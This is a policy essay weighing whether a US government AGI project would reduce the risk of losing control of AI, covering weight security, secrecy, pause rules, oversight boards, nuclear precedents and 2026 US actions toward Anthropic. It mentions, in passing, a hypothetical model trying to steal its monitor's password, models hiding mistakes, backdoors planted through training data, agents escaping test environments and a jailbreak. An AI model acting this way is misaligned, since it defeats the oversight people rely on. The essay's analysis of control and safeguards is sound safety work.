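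AI companies depend on investors and customers, who pay little for finding rare faults in a model that seems to work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, many of them anonymous, for *America's Superintelligence Project*. The Harrises write that companies use today's control methods mostly to protect their brands, for instance by keeping a chatbot from saying something controversial. Anthropic faced a milder form of commercial pressure when it chose the more usable version of Claude Mythos 5.

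A state project could ignore customers, but it would probably have military goals. Gladstone AI wants a national project to work with offensive intelligence operations from the start. It says the project might loosen the barriers that keep an AI system inside a controlled environment so that the system could help with cyberattacks. A company that sells coding assistants has much less reason to release a poorly understood model onto foreign networks.

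Politicians also have deadlines. An official who has promised results before an election has little to gain from delaying the project another year, much like a chief executive before a product launch.

A government project might still have private investors. The largest data center companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of the US government's discretionary budget. Gladstone AI therefore suggests that private investors keep funding the work to make AI more capable and receive a share of what the project earns, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. Those investors would still want a model that the project could sell.

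These incentives affect the risk of losing control because they influence how long a developer looks for faults and what it connects its AI to. Changing the developer's goal might therefore matter more than changing its owner. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies become public laboratories if they fail financially. They argue that the founders of both companies wanted to protect the public from careless corporate AI, but that the need to reward investors then became the priority. The public labs would develop models with oversight from Congress, and something like an electric utility would run the data centers. The labs would try to make AI as useful as possible instead of trying to build AGI, and would limit training according to its costs and benefits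 to the public.

A lab that gave up on AGI would be much less likely to lose control of one. Schneier and Sanders don't make this argument, because they consider the goal of replacing people with AGI fanciful. Their plan depends on a financial collapse that had not happened by December 2026. If only one company failed, the others could keep racing and hire its best researchers. A later government could give the public labs a military goal. Several readers of Schneier's blog said they would not trust the current government to run the labs for the public good.

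Sharing decisions among several governments might make rushing less likely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a partnership between companies and a group of allies led by the United States. It argues that companies are less secure than states, guard poorly against misuse and have strong incentives to race. It also argues that a project with several decision-makers would probably be safer. An ally with less to gain from American military power might well object to a rushed training run, but this would help only if the agreement let the ally block the run.

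### Stopping a state from stealing a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It also describes five security levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

SL5 would make an AI lab more like a weapons laboratory. When the model was not in use, its weights would stay on a network with no outside connection. Guards would supervise everyone who entered, and inspectors would regularly check their devices. Hardware and software would come only from the developer or extremely reliable suppliers.

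RAND also wants eight independent layers of protection, twice as many as at the level below. An attacker with an even chance of getting through each layer would get through four layers one time in 16, and through eight one time in 256. But a trusted employee working for a foreign government may be able to get past several layers at once, in which case the layers are not really independent.

Part of security would be easier for a government project. RAND believes that standard methods cannot currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. AI companies sell access to their models over the internet, but a project without customers could disconnect.

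The developer would also have to protect the building. When Gladstone AI toured a data center with former special forces operators, one of them described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Such an attack could also make theft easier, because the developer might have to move its work to a less secure building to keep up with competitors.

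Gladstone AI says China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies probably had everything. The claim is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews and redacted passages, so outsiders can't check it. State ownership would not guarantee better protection, since RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches.

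In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government can designate secure sites with classified protections and provide the necessary counterintelligence, and that markets don't reward companies for paying for such security. But it recommends public-private partnerships, which would not require the state to decide what to train.

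Some of this cooperation has begun. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a nonprofit project in which more than 50 people from AI labs, national security and industry are helping to write a standard for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. The need for better security is a good argument for government help, but a weaker one for government control.

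Security reduces the risk of losing control mostly indirectly, by protecting a lead that the developer could use to work on safety and by keeping copies of the model away from careless people. The barriers that keep spies out may also keep an AI system in for a while. The Foresight Institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart*, about one of the task force's leaders, says the group wants to contain the risk of losing control in order to "buy time" for alignment research.

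Keeping a model in a secure facility doesn't change its goals. If training has taught it to hide its mistakes, it will hide them just as well on an isolated network, and the staff there will still run its code and follow its advice. Gladstone AI thinks people probably couldn't contain a superintelligence with the wrong goals in the long run.

Good security could prevent misalignment caused by sabotage of the training process, but not misalignment that developers cause by accident. A spy who could alter the training data might give the model a hidden behavior that appeared only after it had passed every test. A former officer of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, told Gladstone AI that the worst outcome would be an American "AI superweapon" with a Chinese or Russian backdoor.

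### Who would notice a mistake?

Ideas are even harder to protect than weights. Researchers told Gladstone AI that some insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain them to another in ten minutes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement equals more than two years of ordinary progress. One careless conversation could therefore give China more than the seven months by which it trails the United States on average, if China had the chips to use the idea.

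The main defense Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalization, which means letting each person know only part of the work. The highest levels of protection would also restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some of these measures might require a government's help.

The same measures could make faults harder to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that training AGI in secret would leave too few people to notice errors. If each qualified reviewer had a 1% chance of spotting a particular fault (an invented figure), 20 reviewers working separately would have an 18% chance of finding it, and 500 would have a 99% chance. The real benefit of adding reviewers would be smaller, because experts with similar training overlook similar things, and most outsiders would see less than the people on the project. But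 outside reviewers sometimes disagree with a developer about important matters, as METR did with Anthropic about AI-accelerated research.

Openness also has risks, because rivals can read whatever a project publishes. An account of how a model got past its monitors might reveal how the developer trained it, and might show a spy how to get past the same monitors. A project could publish the failure without the training method, or give security clearances to outside experts. Either would be better than complete secrecy, although the project would still decide what outsiders saw.

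Companies keep secrets too. Gladstone AI reports that some labs use their policy teams to filter what officials learn and forbid researchers to speak to the government directly. But government secrecy can be much stricter. An engineer who gives a company's secrets to a newspaper may lose her job and be sued, while one who reveals classified information can go to prison. Secrecy protects against theft, but it makes misalignment and misuse harder to discover.

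### Would the researchers stay?

Strict security would also limit who could work on the project. A senior researcher at a leading American lab told Gladstone AI that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Gladstone AI calls Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI, but warns that China's government can pressure them through relatives at home. Gladstone AI wants investigators to examine researchers' families and travel, monitor their communications and inspect their phones. It would also move the work to remote sites.

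Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, half of them born abroad. If a third of those born abroad fail or refuse the vetting, and a tenth of everyone else quits, the project loses 250 people, a quarter of the lab's researchers. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good evidence about the real ones. Gladstone AI expects many of the best researchers to put up with the conditions because they regard the work as a calling. Schneier and Sanders would also cut the highest salaries to civil service levels, and accept that some people would leave.

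Losing staff could make a loss of control more or less likely. If every developer slowed down, each would have more time to examine its models. But if a rival kept going, the project would lose part of its lead, and with fewer safety researchers it would make worse use of the lead it had left. The people who stayed might also be the most determined to finish, and so the least likely to argue for stopping. AI already writes most of the code at leading labs, so a project could perhaps lose many programmers without slowing down much, but fewer people would then understand what the AI had written.

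Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists who spoke to Gladstone AI, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. They thought it would be too slow to move people and money around. Gladstone AI wants officials to supervise the project and closely monitor its security, control and chain of command. It wants the labs as partners because they have the technical expertise, so even this plan for a national project leaves much of the technical work to companies.

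### Who could order a stop?

A government's greatest advantage over a company in preventing a loss of control is probably that it could set the same limits for every developer in the country and halt them all at once. A company can stop only its own work. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

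A government doesn't need to own a lab to have this power. The US showed this in June 2026 when it restricted one of Anthropic's models, although the restriction covered the use of a finished model, not the training of a new one. Owning one lab also wouldn't stop the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes among its unanswered questions how a national project could bring in other developers and how the government could prohibit projects that didn't comply.

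It is less clear that a government would use the power to halt the work when it mattered most. A president who believed China was two months behind would be as tempted to continue as a chief executive with a competitor two months behind. Gladstone AI wants the project to be able to halt if control looks too difficult, but Gladstone also makes a substantial lead over China the top priority. Those aims conflict if evidence of danger appears when the lead is small.

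The government can overrule a company that refuses to stop, but if the government runs the project and refuses to stop, the decision falls to Congress, the courts or the voters. If the project is secret, they may not know there is anything to decide.

### A design for a safer state project

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the United States should merge its AGI projects, but she sets out how to make a merged project less dangerous. She proposes seven safety features:

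- rules for reporting dangers
- rules for pausing
- a board with legal power over training
- separate teams for auditing the project and estimating its risks
- an office for intelligence on rivals and for planning how to handle crises
- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on research by AI systems

Suppose the project is training a new model, and an engineer reading the logs finds that the model has twice tried to get the password for the system that monitors it. Both attempts failed, and her team leader thinks they were a harmless side effect of a debugging exercise.

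Under the rules that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) grew by a set factor. OpenAI's safety policy used a factor of two, Anthropic's used four and Google DeepMind's used six. If effective compute grew tenfold, a factor of two would trigger reports at two, four and eight times the starting level, while a factor of four or six would trigger only one report. The engineer's discovery might not trigger a report if the list covered stealing passwords but not failed attempts to steal them.

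The engineer could still stop the training run without her team leader's permission. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff do so by telling a designated senior employee, whom the project would keep away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line stop it. A saboteur could abuse this power, so longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The weak point is that the engineer would have to halt a very expensive run because of two lines in a log, against her boss's advice.

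Within an hour, she might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk monitoring teams. If they took the threat seriously, the board and a senior official would hear about it a few hours later. The most urgent warnings would also go straight to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse bases this channel on CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

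Meanwhile, the team leader might train the model to leave the password alone. This quick fix would give everyone a reason to restart the run and go home, but even if the attempts stopped, the model might only have become better at hiding them. Hastings-Woodhouse and Gladstone AI both warn against such hasty patches.

The risk monitoring team would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe if training continued. Hastings-Woodhouse separates this team from the people who manage the risk, so that it has less reason to adjust its estimate to suit a decision. She admits that there is no established method for this. The team might put the risk at 2% but say that anything from 0.1% to 20% was plausible, and people for and against continuing could each quote the figure they preferred.

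The board, a group of civilian technical experts with powers granted by Congress, would make the final decision. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk was acceptably low. Resuming the run would require more than a simple majority. If the board had five members and needed four votes, any two could keep the run stopped. This is the most valuable part of the design because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue rather than on the engineer.

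Politics could still push a government project to continue training despite the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt training alone, but would leave the decision to resume with the board. She suggests choosing its members much as the United States chooses its nuclear regulators, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. A president who wanted to continue could nominate people likely to agree, ask Congress to change the law, or say that China was about to win. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep the office that tracks rivals separate from the developers, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. But she suggests the office could belong to the Defense Department, which might have its own reasons to continue.

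These safeguards could all fail together in a crisis, even if they normally work well. If everyone believes China is close to winning, the engineer is more likely to keep quiet, her team to accept a patch, and the board to accept a weak safety case.

Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that strictly followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. She thinks its leaders should accept this. Her design could make a state project much safer, but a government that created the project to win a race might never agree to it.

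### What a regulator could require

A government could apply most of these features to private companies without taking them over.

| Safety feature | Could a regulator require it? |
|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous capabilities | Yes, with legal protection for employees who report them |
| Rules for pausing | Yes, as a condition of a license to train |
| A board that can refuse a training run | Yes, as a public agency with power over every developer |
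| Separate audit and risk monitoring | Yes, with inspectors who can see the companies' internal records |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | This is the government's own job, and it needn't own a lab to do it |
| Research on verifying agreements | The government could fund this separately |
| Limits on research by AI systems | Yes, but violations would be hard to detect |

Some of Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents already involve private companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order did not specify which tests to run, but a new law could. Her closest model for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has nearly 3,000 employees and oversees 54 nuclear power plants. The commission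 expects a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

Limits on AI research would be the hardest to enforce, because companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to do at least 30 times as much reviewing to keep up, so she wants a firm limit on the speed-up. Inspectors enforcing that limit would need records of how a company used its own models and the right to question researchers without a manager present.

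A state project would have some advantages over a regulated company. It could cut its models off from the internet, and officials would not depend on a company to tell them what was happening. But a regulator can halt a company's training run without damaging its own project. A president who halts a national project has to admit that the government's own AI may be unsafe, possibly just when a rival seems to be catching up. The president might also put pressure on a regulator, but the company, as a separate institution, could still object in court if officials told it to hurry.

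## What does the record of governments suggest?

History provides some evidence about whether a government would keep out spies, admit a mistake or stop its own project. States have run extremely dangerous technology since the 1940s, and since late 2025 the United States has been testing its powers over AI. The few old cases show some of what success depended on, but not how often governments succeed.

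### The atomic bomb project

Arthur Compton's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere came from the physicist Edward Teller, who suggested in 1942 that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They thought a runaway reaction unlikely at any temperature, but called for more work because the reasoning was complicated and had little experimental support.

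This precedent is encouraging because a military project in a hurry listened to an alarming idea from one of its own scientists and worked out the answer before going ahead. An AGI project would have much less to base such a calculation on. Bethe knew what air consists of and roughly how hot a bomb would get, but no equation connects a model's weights to whether it would resist correction. Unlike a bomb, an AI system might also have goals, and it might behave differently when it is being watched.

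Even calculations based on good physics were sometimes wrong. In 1954 the designers of a hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The bomb project was much less successful at keeping its secrets. It had guards, remote sites and censored mail, and most workers knew only their own part of the job. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom the British had vetted, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who was 19, independently passed on secrets too. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. A month earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

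Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building the atomic bomb. That is longer than the seven months by which Chinese AI models have trailed American ones on average. Stolen weights might save a rival even more of the work, because a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model immediately, while the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. Spies could also break into an AI project's computer network, and the bomb project had no such network.

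The project also outlasted its original purpose. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. About 70 scientists signed a petition in July 1945 asking President Truman to hold back from using the bomb, but it didn't reach him in time. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed such dissent, and warns against repeating this with AI. Evidence that a rival is behind may likewise not be enough to slow an AGI project.

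### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used military records to compare two theories about dangerous technology. The first is that an organization can avoid nearly all serious accidents if it puts safety first, trains constantly, installs backups and learns from its errors. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that accidents are bound to happen in complicated systems where one failure quickly leads to another. Sagan found that the second theory fitted the records better, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war had made American nuclear weapons look like a good case for the first.

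One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. This set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At one in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

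Some of the precautions created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber with four hydrogen bombs flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if contact with the station was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the station. A nuclear explosion there could have destroyed the station and looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Using one AI model to monitor another might similarly add a danger if people trusted the monitor too much.

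The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of one had been 1% a year, an invented figure, the world would still have had a 64% chance of getting through 45 years of Cold War without one. Even at 5% a year, the chance would have been about 10%. Three years without a disaster at a government AGI project would be even weaker evidence of safety.

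Sagan also found that the military was poor at learning from its mistakes, partly because people had reasons to hide them and secrecy kept outsiders from looking. The bear incident became widely known about thirty years after it happened. Anthropic took seven months to notice one of its models' intrusions but then told the public within weeks, whereas a classified project might never have told anyone.

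### Submarine reactors and an anthrax leak

The US Navy's nuclear reactors are the best example of a state running something dangerous well. By the Navy's account, they have operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program for more than thirty years and personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join. His engineers built a working reactor on land before they put one in a submarine. Rickover's old office is still responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. Its directors serve for eight years, so a president can't easily replace one for being too cautious.

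State ownership doesn't explain this safety record, because two other state programs used related technology at about the same time and had fatal accidents. In 1961, a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. The same year, a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its cooling, and eight sailors died of radiation sickness within a month. The Soviet Union had hurried to build K-19 to catch up with the Americans.

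An AGI project could copy Rickover's way of selecting staff and the director's long term in office, but it would be much harder to copy the experience the Navy built up slowly. The Navy has used the same basic type of reactor for seventy years, whereas AI companies replace their best models within months. Reactor engineers also understand the process they are trying to control better than AI developers understand their models.

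An accident in a secret Soviet weapons program killed at least 66 people in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had told the next shift. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records. Some Western scientists found the official story plausible. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and in 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

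The missing filter and the misconfigured test environments of 2026 were both ordinary mistakes that broke a barrier people were relying on. But anthrax rarely spreads from one person to another, while an AI system that got out might copy itself, and it might have been looking for a way out.

Secrecy can hide such a disaster even in a democracy with a free press, which should be better at exposing it. In December 1949, the US government deliberately released radioactive iodine from its plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, over the surrounding area in a secret experiment. The public learned of it in 1986, after 36 years, compared with 13 years for the Soviet cover-up.

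### How useful are nuclear comparisons?

American officials often compare AI with the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticizes this comparison. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the harm follows within half an hour. The head of an AI company decides whether to release a model, and the harm comes later, if people misuse it. Releasing such a powerful capability to the public has no parallel with nuclear weapons.

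Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power. This weakens the case for running AGI the way the United States runs its nuclear weapons, since decisions about AGI would pass from a few chief executives to one president. The comparison is even less useful for loss of control, because a nuclear chain of command exists to make sure that the right person gives the order and would not help if the weapon stopped following orders.

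The comparison with nuclear weapons is more useful when applied to materials. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that nuclear weapons and large AI models both require scarce physical inputs. A government can track advanced chips much as it tracks uranium, even if it can't determine a model's goals.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose the Apollo program as a better model than the Manhattan Project. The two programs each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today. But Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology spread through the economy. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, a former chief AI officer at the Defense Department, expect AGI to resemble a general-purpose technology more than a wonder weapon. They want a national program that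 would spread the use of AGI, fund safety research and avoid alarming China.

Apollo was also a race, and haste contributed to the fire that killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. But the accident was public. Congress held hearings, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no astronauts on Apollo missions for 20 months. The United States still reached the Moon first. This is probably the best precedent for a government halting a prestigious project in the middle of a race. However, NASA halted flights only after the fatal fire, and a halt after a loss of control over AGI might come too late.

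### What the US government has done about AI

The US government's recent actions show what it has wanted from AI companies so far and which powers it has been willing to use. They can't show how well it would run an AGI project, because it has not yet run one.

| Action | Legal power | Main aim | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | The president's authority over federal agencies | Scientific and economic advantage | Probably small |
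| Pressure on Anthropic, early 2026 | Rules for military suppliers, and a threat to use the Defense Production Act | Military access | Would have removed a safeguard |
| Early government access to new models, June 2026 | None that binds companies | Cybersecurity and protection from theft | Helpful if testers look for misalignment |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Export controls | Preventing misuse | Stopped the use of the models, but not training |
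| Public stakes in AI companies, proposed in June 2026 | A new law, or the companies' consent | Sharing the profits | Depends on the votes attached to the shares |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Public confidence in AI safety | Possibly useful, but voluntary |

The Genesis Mission sounds most like a national AI project. *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* (Collins, 2025) describes it as an effort to speed up scientific discovery and strengthen American leadership in AI. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and use them to train AI for research. In his order, President Trump compares the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the order doesn't include plans to build AGI or take over a company. A president can give such orders to federal agencies without a new law, although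 Congress still controls their budgets.

### The dispute over military use

Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, objected to these limits. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to accept government contracts. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that the department then ended its agreement with Anthropic and in March declared the company a supply chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems.

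The two measures are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as essential to the military and the other treats it as too risky to use. It is also unclear whether the Defense Production Act lets the government demand a product a company doesn't already make, such as a model retrained to accept orders it now refuses. EFF, a civil liberties group, argued that the sanctions were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal. A court blocked them with a preliminary injunction, which applies only while the case continues. Without the injunction, EFF says, the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

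The department also had a reasonable argument that in a democracy, elected officials and courts should decide which military uses of AI are lawful, and that a contractor with a veto could leave soldiers without a tool in the middle of a war. But that argument is about who gives the orders. The rule the department was trying to remove kept a person involved in decisions to kill, and that person might also notice when an AI system had stopped behaving as intended.

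Other companies were willing to supply the military. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the department announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Slashdot reports that 856 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their bosses to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but thought this unlikely on the current path.

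### The withdrawal of two models

On June 2, Trump signed an order that asked companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. He had put off an earlier version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026). The new order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, lists its purposes as defending computer systems, protecting American technology from theft and developing the country's AI capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

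Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned them off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

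Export controls were an odd tool for this. They usually restrict the sale of goods such as chips and weapons abroad, but US rules also count sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. This let officials act quickly, without new legislation or a trial. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the use of these controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

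Anthropic said the government believed it had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risk. The Council on Foreign Relations notes other claimed explanations for the order, including that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission and that the order continued the quarrel over military use.

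In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the former Trump adviser Dean Ball calls the move "baffling" because the administration had been willing to let China buy more advanced chips while cutting off close allies from these models. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that cybersecurity executives warned the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Many defenders were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems.

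The order didn't last long. The government let selected organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls completely on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards, and it restored Fable to customers on July 1.

This is the best evidence so far that a democratic government can make a leading company stop using a model. The company complied after one letter. But a jailbreak is mainly a misuse problem, because it helps users get a model to do what they want. Under the controls, Anthropic could also still train new models and have American employees run the old ones. A ban on foreign users would not help prevent an attack like the one Mythos 5 made on a real company during a test. To prevent a loss of control, a government would need power over training and testing,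 and export controls are a poor way to get it.

The episode also made it harder for companies to refuse the voluntary arrangement for early access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing", because a company that refuses to cooperate now knows what might happen. Supporters of stricter rules might welcome licensing if it came with published standards, as licenses normally do. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) criticizes the government for not having published its framework by October, which meant outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether reviewers were looking for signs that a model might resist control.

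### The debate over public ownership

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay by giving half their stock to a public fund. The fund would pay dividends and give the public votes and seats on company boards. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Altman had been suggesting something similar to officials for months, and the administration already had stakes in about 20 companies, including the chip maker Intel.

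The two plans would give the government very different powers. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that officials had discussed companies handing over shares voluntarily, with the returns going to the public. Shares without votes would give the government no say over training. Sanders wants the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans, which might include a decision to carry out a dangerous training run. His plan would need an act of Congress, and companies would probably challenge it in court as an unconstitutional seizure of property.

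Public ownership could also make the government less willing to stop development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fund owned half of a $1 trillion company and that a six-month pause would cut the company's value by a fifth. The fund would lose $100 billion, and households expecting a dividend would notice the loss.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". He feared a central government AI that could watch citizens, rewrite history and enforce political conformity. Many people who worry about AGI share his fear of concentrated power, though he opposes most of the regulation they want.

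Adam Thierer makes a broader case against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to both "hard" nationalization, where the government owns AI, and "soft" nationalization, through government stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that companies find out what works by competing, while officials with a stake in the industry would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support. He thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows the dangers to innovation and free speech. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

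Thierer's argument works well for most products, where a company that makes a bad choice loses money and others learn from it. It works less well for a loss of control, because the company would bear only a small part of the harm and there might be no chance to try again. This is an argument for safety rules, which Thierer's position allows to some extent, but it doesn't show that the state should own the companies.

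Most of the June debate was about jobs, profits and political power. The Cairo Review does mention a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. It describes the bill as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan.

### The accord and the audits

The White House Accord of September 29 was closer to a policy on loss of control. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined. The signatories made voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The document is one page long and sets no penalties. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) says it left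 open the possibility of later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Four officials lead it, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no budget and no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can't order a company to stop anything, although some of its leaders have powers of their own. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. The commission can demand documents and punish unfair or deceptive business practices, but it generally acts after something has gone wrong.

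The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide what to recommend. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. The report's three subjects include "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The Force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

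Its members disagree about how much oversight they want. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worries that new rules would slow development, while some senior officials outside the Force have encouraged more oversight. Scott Kupor, another of its leaders, says everyone agrees "we need to win" and argues that fixed rules would soon be outdated. This is a fair objection to writing technical limits into law, but Congress could instead give an agency the power to update them, as it does for nuclear reactors.

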